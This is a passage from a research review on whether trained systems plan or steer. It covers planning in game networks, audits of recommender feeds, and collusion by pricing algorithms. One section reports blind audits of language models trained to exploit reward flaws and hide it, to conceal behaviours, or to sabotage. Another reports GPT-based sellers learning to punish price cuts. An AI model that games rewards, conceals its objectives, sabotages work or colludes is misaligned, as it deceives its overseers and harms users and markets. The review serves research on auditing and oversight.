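| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second type of network and a second game, but they leave open whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

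*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces the plans of a network of the same design to its weights. The network stores its working memory in 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, and the paper identifies 59 of them as path channels. A high number in a "right" channel, for example, means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps caused a 57.6 percent drop in the share of levels solved, compared with 10.5 percent for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3 percent drop, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

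The weights also show how the network compares routes. Obstacles produce negative numbers that spread back along a route and erase it. Where two routes conflict, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that learned optimizers that act in an environment exist. Their network also shows how an auditor could miss part of a goal. Training deducted 0.1 from the reward for every step, and the agent usually preferred short routes, but the path channels don't record route length. The preference comes from how the search runs, because shorter routes connect box and target sooner. An auditor who searched the path channels for a penalty on long routes would have found nothing. A strict reader of Hubinger and colleagues' definition could therefore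 question whether the network represents its whole objective.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which reads a position and immediately gives a probability for every legal move. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version didn't.

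Their main method was activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, transferred some activations from the second run into the first, and measured the effect on the probability of the correct move. Patching the square where the player would move after the opponent's reply had an unusually large effect. Doing so in one of the later layers could typically lower the probability of the correct first move from 50 percent to 13 percent. A probe identified this square with 92 percent accuracy, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

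Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025) later found evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead (*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*).

However, a plan inside a network doesn't always determine what the network does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Look-ahead was working normally, and patching showed that it still affected the probability of the correct move. But most of the solutions sacrificed a piece, and the last layers favoured safer moves. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counter this bias, the network solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles.

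A recommender could contain an accurate forecast of how a post will change someone, but its later layers, or a filter elsewhere in the pipeline, could determine what the person sees. An auditor who found only the forecast would overestimate its importance.

### A language model's map of a grid

The evidence is less complete for language models. Arghal and colleagues combined their behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B with probes that decoded a map of the grid and a plan of the next ten moves. On average, 82.5 percent of the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map, but about 87 percent were optimal on the real grid, which weakens the evidence that the model was using the decoded map. The researchers attribute the gap to the decoded map being blurry, since they had to pick a single position from it for the agent and another for the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the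 map accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but allowing more candidates also makes chance matches more likely.

The results also depended on the probe. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network decoded 75.7 percent of squares correctly and a linear probe 39.1 percent. But a more powerful probe can compute part of the answer itself, so its success is weaker evidence of what the model represents. When decoding the model's plans, Arghal and colleagues limited this problem by making the decoder predict all ten moves at once, so that it couldn't base later moves on its earlier guesses. Before the model had reasoned, the decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3 percent of cases, against 0.1 percent for random guessing. After the model had reasoned, the decoder predicted the next move better but long sequences worse.

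Arghal and colleagues also tried activation patching. Changing a single layer at the text positions where they had read the map had no effect on the model's moves. Patching worked only when they changed all layers at once, either where the prompt describes the grid or just before the model gives its move. The readable map may therefore be a by-product that the model doesn't use.

But the failed patches don't prove this. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that patching one place at a time can miss effects that depend on two places together. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, patching both places at once made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible.

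### What a capable agent must know

To plan, an agent needs some knowledge of what its actions lead to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have this knowledge encoded in its policy. The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and fixed probabilities of moving between them. It applies to agents that see the full state, make no random choices, and accept goals as input, such as "reach A, then B".

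Let n be the largest number of steps in a goal that the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate, so that its chance of achieving any such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads to a certain state, an observer can recover an estimate from the policy with

error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 24 percentage points when n is 11 and about 7 when n is 101.

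In the proof, an observer offers the agent a choice between two goals. For example, to estimate how often a door opens, the observer could let the agent pursue either "it opens at most 30 times in 100 tries" or "it opens more than 30 times". A competent agent will choose the goal it is more likely to achieve. By moving the threshold until the agent's choice switches, the observer learns roughly how likely the door is to open on each try.

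In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, this kind of procedure recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the environment or choose at random, though the estimates are less accurate for agents that choose at random.

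The theorem shows that the policy contains knowledge about the environment, not that the agent uses this knowledge to plan. It can't reveal a hidden goal either, since the observer supplies the goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover any of these probabilities from the choices of an optimal myopic agent.

Most recommenders don't meet the theorem's conditions, because training fixes their objective and they have no input for a new one. A language-model agent that tunes a recommender, as in Meta's *CORAL*, comes closer to meeting them. If it could pursue many different long-term goals for a platform's users, it would probably need a good model of how those users change.

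### Blind audits for a hidden objective

In a blind audit, one group trains a model to have an objective and another group tries to discover it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a language model trained to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal that it did so. Three of the four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

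Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the exercise with AI auditors, which could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single auditor succeeded 13 percent of the time, and often failed because it stuck to an early idea. Running many auditors in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 percent. Both the data search and the interpretability tools were key to success. These rates may overstate the auditors' ability, since Anthropic also used this exercise to develop them.

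*AuditBench* extends the test to 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it rarely discloses when asked. An AI auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many documents for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
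| Chat, plus many answers with the opening words already written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into many features, only a few of them active at once, that people can try to label. In a model that cheated on programming tests, it found features for the format of test inputs and outputs, but the auditor still asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

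One of the 14 behaviours was steering conversations so that users became emotionally attached to the model. The auditor reliably identified it through ordinary chat because it showed in normal replies. Subtler steering over several months would be much harder to spot this way.

People still add a good deal to such audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a researcher working with an automated auditor correctly distinguished three saboteurs from two harmless models, while the automated auditor alone exposed only one saboteur.

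Every *AuditBench* model had a hidden behaviour to find. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that brief, targeted training may leave clearer traces than a goal that emerges gradually. Their best tools are of little use on an ordinary ranking model, which outputs scores and can't continue a document. Auditors of such models would have to rely more on behavioural experiments and on interpretability tools, which had mixed results.

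### What carries over to recommenders

Researchers have begun to apply the same tools to recommenders. *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes how to extract features from a recommender's activations and match them to readable concepts using item titles and categories. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) reports that strengthening or weakening a feature changes how much the recommendations favour items with a given property. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) uses probes to study how a recommender takes in written descriptions of its users. These methods concern what an item is like or what a user likes now, but to find steering, an auditor would need to look for representations of how the user will change.

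Unlike the game-playing networks, large recommenders usually keep much of their knowledge in embedding tables, which hold a learned list of numbers for each user or item. Suppose some videos are habit-forming and training rewards return visits. Training could gradually change those videos' entries until the videos rank higher for everyone. The recommender would then promote habit-forming videos without representing habits or comparing possible futures.

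Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender is an even clearer case. It carried out its three-stage plan by looking up numbers in a table with one entry for each combination of situation and action. By Hubinger and colleagues' definition it was not an optimizer, because all the searching had happened in training. An auditor who looked only for a learned optimizer would therefore have cleared it. The table would still have contained a clue, since it must have given high values to some posts that users rarely clicked.

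In other pipelines, the optimization may happen in an outer loop rather than in a network. If such a loop selected the ranking weights, an auditor couldn't tell why from the weights alone and would need to know which alternatives the loop tried and how it scored them.

Where a network does rank posts, an auditor could train a probe to predict each user's interests a week later. Success would mean little by itself, because any good click predictor represents a user's current interests, and these usually resemble next week's. The auditor could run the same probe on the user's raw history and on an untrained network for comparison, as the game researchers did. A more informative probe would predict how a particular post will change the user, beyond what their present interests predict. Training it would require data from posts shown to users at random, since otherwise its predictions could reflect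 differences between the people who see each post rather than the effect of seeing it.

The auditor would then have to alter the predicted change while keeping the predicted click the same. If the ranking stayed the same, even when several places were patched together, the network probably wouldn't be using the information to choose posts. If the ranking changed, the network would be using the predicted effect on the user to choose posts, though possibly by design. YouTube's ranking system, for instance, learns to estimate satisfaction over the following days, and representing anything that affects later viewing would help it do so. To find out whether such a system succeeds by suiting people's interests or by changing them, an auditor would have to alter its representations of the two separately, which may be impossible if the network doesn't keep them apart.

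## What have audits of live recommenders established?

Audits of live recommenders have established that ranking changes what people click, and a few experiments have found that it also changes how people feel about political opponents or current events. No audit appears to have shown that a recommender chooses its outputs because of such effects. Most auditors work outside the company, where they can't probe a model's activations or retrain it, so they compare feeds or the people who read them.

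*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) defines a causal audit metric by three choices: what to change, which outcome to observe, and how to turn that outcome into a number. An auditor can change the recommendations and observe how users react, or change a user's behaviour and observe how the recommendations shift. Neither comparison is enough to identify steering. The auditor would also have to change how users respond to posts and check whether the retrained system adopts a different policy, which no outsider can do on a live platform.

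Even a recommender's ordinary effect on what people view is easy to overestimate. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of Amazon customers who look at winter gloves and then click on a recommended hat. Some of them would have searched for a hat anyway, so the recommendation didn't cause those views. Earlier estimates that recommenders generate roughly 10 to 30 percent of a site's activity included such clicks.

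### Scripted accounts

A scripted account, or sock puppet, is a program that poses as a user. The auditor controls everything it does, so comparing two accounts that behave differently can show how the platform responds to the difference.

For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) completed 323 week-long runs of this kind between April and November 2024. Each account had its own phone, with its location set to New York, Texas or Georgia. Most accounts first watched up to 400 videos from channels that supported one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Accounts trained on Republican videos received about 11.5 percent more material from their own side than accounts trained on Democratic videos. Most of the imbalance came from videos attacking a party. Democratic accounts saw videos against their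 own party at a rate of 14.2 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for Republican accounts.

This skew looks a little like the second stage of Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender, which showed partisans posts from the other side to polarize them. A scripted account can't become polarized, but it could reveal such a plan, because a platform applies its policy to any account it takes for a user's. But there are more ordinary explanations. Eight of the twelve Democratic channels used for training belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones were more often independent creators, and TikTok may group their audiences differently. Anti-Democratic videos may also have held viewers' attention better. Ibrahim and colleagues built 48 models that recommended videos based on public metrics such as likes, plays and follower counts, and these predicted a much smaller skew than the real one.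 But TikTok also has unpublished engagement data, which the models couldn't use. The researchers conclude they can't determine the mechanism.

An earlier audit with 360 scripted accounts, *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, reported the opposite skew on another platform. If both results are right, the skews probably come from each platform's content or rules, not from a general tendency of recommenders.

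Scripts can also adapt to the videos they receive. *AutoLike* (Le, Elmalaki and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to find which likes and skips lead the recommender to show a chosen kind of video. The reward is higher the closer the next video is to a target topic and mood. Full training would have taken thousands of videos per topic, so the live test on TikTok instead used a fixed rule that liked a video if a classifier was confident enough that it matched the target, and otherwise skipped it. The test had eight runs of about 150 videos or more, including a control that only scrolled.

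Accounts that liked videos about pets or sports received two to three times as many of them as the control. Liking sad videos about mental health doubled their number by the end of the training phase and tripled it by the end of the run, even though the script liked none of the last 50 videos. Liking sad videos regardless of subject made no clear difference. All the steering in this experiment came from the auditor, and the results fit a feed that follows its user's apparent interests, though the figures are rough because each target had only one run.

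Recommenders may be harder to steer on some platforms or subjects than on others. Sharma and colleagues define a user's reachability as how far the user can raise the chance of being shown a particular item by changing their own ratings. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Steer the Black-Box?*, tested something similar with language-model agents on recommenders built from film ratings and Amazon toy data. Even after 200 rounds, their best method surfaced only about 55 percent of the target items. In a shorter test, it found 19.6 percent of war films but 6.8 percent of film noir, a genre with only 44 titles. Zhou and colleagues think the models had too little data to link rare items to anything a user might click. Someone who struggles to get a live feed off one subject might suspect the recommender of deliberately keeping them on it, when the cause could be something as ordinary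 as a lack of data.

### Copies of a user who only follow recommendations

Scripted accounts show what a platform would recommend to an invented person. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) studied what recommendations add to a real person's viewing in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They chose 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans. Most of the histories came from people who watched far-right channels.

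For each history, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the person's next 60 videos. The others followed recommendations, taking either the top video in the sidebar, a random one from the sidebar or a random one from the homepage. The researchers define

preference = partisanship of the person's viewing − partisanship of the bot's viewing

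The bots that followed the recommender ended up with less partisan videos than the people did, the opposite of what we would expect if the recommender were pushing people to extremes. The gap was larger for people with more extreme histories. For the bot that took the top sidebar video, each far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by 0.003, so twenty would widen it by 0.06. Scores on this scale typically differ from the average by about 0.08.

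In a second experiment, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a moderate viewer's. After about 30 moderate videos, their sidebar recommendations looked like those of someone who had always watched moderate content. The homepage changed more slowly and still included a few far-right videos after 90 moderate videos.

These results are strong evidence against the popular claim that YouTube was leading viewers to the far right, at least in early 2023. They are less informative about where the viewers' tastes came from, because YouTube's recommendations had helped produce the viewing histories that the bots copied. If a viewer had acquired a taste for far-right channels from recommendations two years earlier, the method would count that taste as the viewer's own preference. The bots also chose videos mechanically, whereas a person might pick the most partisan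 video on a mostly moderate list. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which would probably hide any response that depends on elapsed time.

### Shared feeds and the weight of a reply

Auditors can also ask users to share what their feeds contain. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 Twitter users let a browser extension collect the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared these with the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order.

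Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger than those from the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (measured across the chronological tweets). They also expressed more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Comparing the feeds controlled for people's choices about whom to follow, but people might follow an account and want only its angriest tweets. Milli and colleagues therefore asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, by 0.06, but liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets, by 0.18.

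So the ranking wasn't simply giving people the political tweets they wanted, but it wasn't necessarily steering them either. Twitter's system at the time predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet. A tweet that makes someone angry enough to reply scores well on such a measure, even if it leaves no lasting impression.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap among 715 American users in autumn 2024. They labelled the values expressed in posts, such as caring or tradition, and compared them with the values each user claimed to hold. Posts from followed accounts matched users' own values moderately well (average correlation 0.30), but the values that the ranking promoted correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

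Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies led X to show Democrats more posts that conflicted with their values. People mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but Democrats tended to reply to posts that didn't, and X gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a like. The researchers haven't tested this explanation causally. X cut the weight of a predicted reply in August 2026, so repeating the study would be a reasonable test, although other parts of the ranking have also changed.

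Internal documents from Facebook provide evidence that outsiders lack. In January 2018 the company changed its News Feed to favour "meaningful social interactions", such as comments between friends. Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed documents about the change in 2021, and the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post reported on them. The new formula gave a like one point, an emoji reaction five, and a substantial comment up to 30. Facebook's own researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it now reached more people.

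Facebook staff later lowered the weight of the angry emoji in steps, and set it to zero in September 2020. According to the Washington Post, Facebook's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before.

This was a harmful effect of weights that people had chosen and could revise. Anger raised the score because the formula gave it weight, which didn't require the system to make anyone an angrier person. The 2020 result also suggests that the bonus for angry reactions wasn't needed to keep people active. The publishers' response was a case of auto-induced distributional shift (ADS), since the ranking changed the supply of posts that it then ranked. The documents' main findings can all be explained without assuming that the system favoured outrage as a means of changing what publishers wrote.

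### Rearranging the page

Browser extensions can change a page as well as record it, which lets researchers run experiments on a platform without its cooperation. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, used one to measure performative power, meaning how much a platform can change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. For a set of searches Q and a set of alternative arrangements A, they define it as

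PP = largest value, over arrangements a in A, of (1/|Q|) × Σ E|z₀(q) − zₐ(q)|

where the sum runs over the searches q in Q and E stands for the expected value. In their application, z₀(q) is 1 if the user clicks the result that the search engine normally puts first, and 0 otherwise. The term zₐ(q) records whether the user would click that same result under arrangement a. Performative power is then the largest share of searches in which one of the rearrangements would change whether the user clicks it.

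Because nobody can observe the same search under two arrangements, the extension picked one at random for each search, and the researchers compared average click rates. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded about 57,000 clicks, nearly all on Google, by 85 people. People clicked the first result 43 percent of the time when it kept its place and 24 percent of the time when it swapped places with the second. Swapping it with the third result lowered the rate by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over these clicks was at least 0.27.

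The true figure could be higher, because gains and losses cancel in an average. If the swap made the result lose the click in 30 percent of searches and gain it in 3 percent, the average would fall by 27 points, but the swap would have changed 33 percent of outcomes. Other arrangements could have larger effects. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues estimated that, in searches where shopping boxes normally appear, adding ads and boxes and demoting the first result by one place would together reduce its clicks by 66 percent.

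Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a measured effect gives a lower bound only if the units in the experiment don't interfere with one another, which here means that one rearranged page must not change how a person behaves in later searches. The researchers kept the changes small partly for this reason. In the European Commission's case against Google over its shopping service, an experiment on Bing had to stop after a week because the rearranged results were noticeably worse.

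Performative power measures how much a platform could change its users' behaviour, so an honest search engine and a manipulative one with the same audience could have the same power. The experiment also shows that click records can mislead, because the result placed first got the most clicks on average in every arrangement tested. Retraining a search engine on those clicks alone might confirm each of these orders, even though the original first result attracted more clicks in the top position than its rivals did there.

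*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024. A browser extension changed their X feeds for a week, which was long enough to affect attitudes. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The extension moved these posts down in some participants' feeds and added more of them to others'.

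People who saw fewer such posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both results only just reached statistical significance, but they are in opposite directions, as expected if the posts affect feelings toward the other party. Surveys inside the feed also found that anger changed by about five points on a 100-point scale, though the survey after the experiment found no remaining effect on emotions.

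Since the researchers chose the ranking, the experiment can't show why X ranks posts as it does. It does provide some evidence about whether X has an incentive to polarize, which would require polarized users to be worth more to the system. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, time on X, likes or reposts, but their estimates were too imprecise to settle the question. When hostile content increased, reposts roughly doubled, from 0.52 to 1.07 percent of posts, and even that change wasn't significant. A week is also a short time for any benefit from changed attitudes to appear.

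### Turning the algorithm on and off

Randomly assigning people to a feed is the most direct way to measure its effect. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

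Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suspected that turning an algorithm off might not undo its effects. In summer 2023, without X's involvement, they paid 4,965 American users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one, so the researchers could study switches in both directions. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

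| Outcome | Switched to the ranked feed | Switched to the chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the changes in the first column are statistically significant, but none of those in the second column are. Neither switch affected which party people identified with or how hostile they felt toward the other party.

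Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts, some people began to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after leaving the ranked feed. If this is right, the Meta experiment could have found no effect even if ranked feeds had changed people's attitudes years earlier.

X's pipeline also draws some of its candidate posts from the accounts a user follows. Among people who switched to the ranked feed, 11.7 percent followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. This is field evidence of a kind of ADS that persists, but it is weak evidence of steering. People tend to follow accounts whose posts they enjoy, so a feed that promoted posts only for their immediate appeal would also change whom people follow.

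Other randomized work has found less evidence of an effect. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes four experiments in which just under 9,000 people watched videos on a site built to resemble YouTube. Making the recommendations more partisan had no detectable short-term polarizing effect. The researchers don't rule out effects from long exposure or on a small group of vulnerable viewers. They also built the recommendations themselves, so these experiments, like Piccardi's, test how partisan content affects people, not what a live recommender is optimizing for.

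### Why different causes leave the same trace

Suppose a user's feed contains more angry posts every month. The user may have begun to follow angrier accounts because of events in the news. The feed may also be showing angry posts because it predicts they will get more clicks, or because they turn people into heavier users. All three causes would produce amplification, meaning that angry posts appear more often than they otherwise would.

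The last two explanations can lead to the same feed. In an invented example, a week of angry posts permanently raises a user's chance of clicking on one from 6 to 9 percent. If calm posts get clicks 5 percent of the time, a myopic feed and a feed trained for long-term clicks would both show angry posts from the start. The user would change in the same way under both, so we couldn't distinguish them from any record of posts and clicks.

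Now suppose calm posts get clicks 7 percent of the time. A myopic feed would keep showing calm posts, since 7 is more than 6. A long-term feed would do better by showing angry posts for a week, because it would lose about 7 clicks that week and gain about 14 every week afterwards. The strongest sign of steering would therefore be a run of posts that the system predicts will get fewer clicks at first, followed by a change in the user that makes up for the lost clicks.

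None of these audits looked for that sign, and looking for it would require the platform's own predictions. Milli and colleagues found that people didn't want the political tweets they were shown, but this finding is not a substitute, because people often click on things they say they don't want.

Sceptics of emergent steering can cite an experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, in which bots that followed YouTube's recommendations were led to more moderate videos. Panel studies that their paper cites found that people's viewing of radical content on YouTube didn't rise over time on average, and closely tracked what they viewed elsewhere on the web. X's published ranking formula rewards each post for the reactions it is predicted to get, which is enough to explain a good deal of anger on the platform without emergent steering.

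The best evidence for steering is Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, in which several weeks of ranking changed people's opinions and the accounts they followed, and the TikTok skew that public engagement figures couldn't explain. A fair objection is that auditors have mostly looked in the wrong place, since nearly all of this work measures political content on X, YouTube and TikTok. Kuaishou's retention system has the clearest incentive of any live system to change its users, because it earns reward when people come back sooner. The likely change is a stronger habit of opening the app, which a partisanship score would not detect.

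## Has unplanned strategy been found in pricing software and chatbots?

Researchers have found unplanned strategy in simulated pricing software and in chatbots trained on feedback from simulated users. The evidence from real markets and products is weaker. German petrol prices rose after stations adopted pricing software, and ChatGPT flattered its users after a 2025 update, but simpler explanations could account for both. Unplanned strategy is still easier to detect here than in feeds, where auditors mostly measure content and its effects on readers, because economists can calculate what a competing seller would charge and anyone can read what a chatbot writes.

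### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two sellers that set prices by Q-learning, the method Kasirzadeh and Evans used for their recommender. Each seller had a unit cost of 1 and picked one of 15 prices in every period, observing only what both had charged in the period before. The sellers learned independently and could communicate only through their prices.

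If each seller simply gave the best reply to the other's current price, both would charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.9. The researchers place the learned outcome between these two reference points:

profit gain = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 means competition and 1 means full monopoly profit. The average gain was between 0.7 and 0.9 across 10,000 combinations of learning settings. It was 0.85 in the setting that Calvano and colleagues studied most closely, and fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

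High prices alone don't prove a strategy, because the sellers may have failed to learn that a price cut would pay. The researchers therefore ran an intervention:

1. They trained the sellers until neither policy had changed for 100,000 periods.
2. They forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most immediately.
3. They let both sellers follow their learned policies again and recorded the prices.

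After one seller was forced to cut its price, the other cut its own in the next period, and then both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other seller dropped to about 1.54 regardless of the size of the forced cut. In more than 95 percent of cases, this response made the forced cut unprofitable for the seller that made it. Economists call this pattern a reward-punishment scheme, and many use the word "collusion" only for high prices that depend on one.

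The most telling result came from small forced price cuts, after which both prices fell below the level of the forced cut before recovering. A system that merely drifts back to its resting point after a disturbance would not be expected to move further away first.

Calvano and colleagues also removed the conditions necessary for punishment to work. With a discount factor of 0.35, the gain fell to 0.16, and the coarse list of available prices could account for up to 0.12 of that. Sellers with no memory of past prices can't punish anyone, and they earned only slightly more than competitive profits.

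The software learned slowly, with a typical run taking about 850,000 periods, or several years if each period lasted a few minutes. Companies could train their software in advance, but the coordination was specific to each pair. When the researchers matched trained sellers with new partners, the gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, but then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

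### High prices without a strategy

Learning algorithms can also reach high prices by mistake. If one tries a low price while its rival happens to be testing an even lower one, it earns little, records the low price as a bad choice and rarely tries it again. If the rival makes the same kind of mistake, both may stay at high prices even though neither punishes the other for undercutting.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) cites two such critiques. Abada and Lambin showed that seemingly collusive outcomes can come from imperfect exploration. Den Boer and colleagues examined the algorithm that Calvano's team used and concluded that the simulations do not give enough evidence that such algorithms systematically learn collusive strategies.

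A later simulation shows that error alone can raise prices. In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) simulated Q-learning sellers with no memory of past prices. In most runs the sellers settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable competitive outcome of 0.50 and 0.55. Without memory the sellers could not have been following a punishment scheme, and the researchers attribute the high prices to inaccurate estimates of what each price earns.

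Price data would look much the same whether punishment or exploration errors kept prices high, so the forced price cut helps distinguish the two. Exploration errors don't readily explain why the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' simulations responded to cuts so consistently, or why the response usually made cutting unprofitable. In about half of the runs, each seller's policy was the best reply to the other's, and the average loss from falling short of the best reply was only 0.2 percent. The simulations are good evidence that Q-learning can produce punishment, but they don't show which cause of high prices is more common in commercial software.

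The field evidence is ambiguous in the same way. Assad and colleagues, whose work Hartline and colleagues summarize, studied petrol stations in Germany. Where two stations competed, prices rose substantially after both had switched from manual to algorithmic pricing. Software that had learned to punish a rival's price cuts would explain this, but so would software that is slow to learn that price cuts are profitable, or software that follows a fixed rule of matching the rival's price. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to force a price cut at a real station or examine the software.

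### Language models as sellers

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each copy received prices and its own sales and profits from up to 100 past periods, and wrote notes for its next turn. The instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion, retaliation or the kind of competitor it faced.

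The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs for each, and prices ended above the competitive level under both. One prompt repeated that the model should not undermine profitability. The other pointed out that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. The first prompt led to clearly higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. When asked, models given the first prompt also answered that undercutting sells more, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the difference.

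A possible reason appears in the models' notes, where 221 of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes affected prices. When they reset runs to an earlier period and replaced one model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, that model set substantially higher prices. The sellers' price histories also fit a reward-punishment scheme, in which a price cut by one seller leads the other to charge lower prices for several periods.

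According to the August 2026 version of the paper, the results hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Unlike the Q-learning sellers, these models may have learned the strategy before the experiment, since business advice about price wars is easy to find in ordinary text. Fish and colleagues leave open what in the models' training produces the behaviour.

*Institutional AI* (2026) describes experiments in which firms run by language models divided markets without communicating directly. It also reports work by Affonso (2026) in which platforms and sellers independently learned complementary ways to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants.

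### Testing logged prices for regret

The 2024 paper by Hartline and colleagues proposes an audit that needs only a seller's records. It measures regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned per round by replacing its prices with better ones while its rivals' prices and the demand stayed as they were:

regret = the largest average of [profit at σ(p) − profit at p], over all swap rules σ

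Here p is the price charged in a round, and a swap rule replaces each price with another, such as charging 0.50 whenever the price was 0.60. A competing seller's regret shrinks towards zero because it learns to give roughly the best response to its market, while a colluding seller's regret stays above zero because it keeps passing up profitable price cuts.

In a small case based on the market in their example, each buyer places a random value between 0 and 1 on each of two products. The buyer chooses the product whose value exceeds its price by more, or buys nothing if neither is worth more than its price. The table shows what the first seller would earn per buyer at four prices, for two possible unit costs, if the second seller always charges 0.65.

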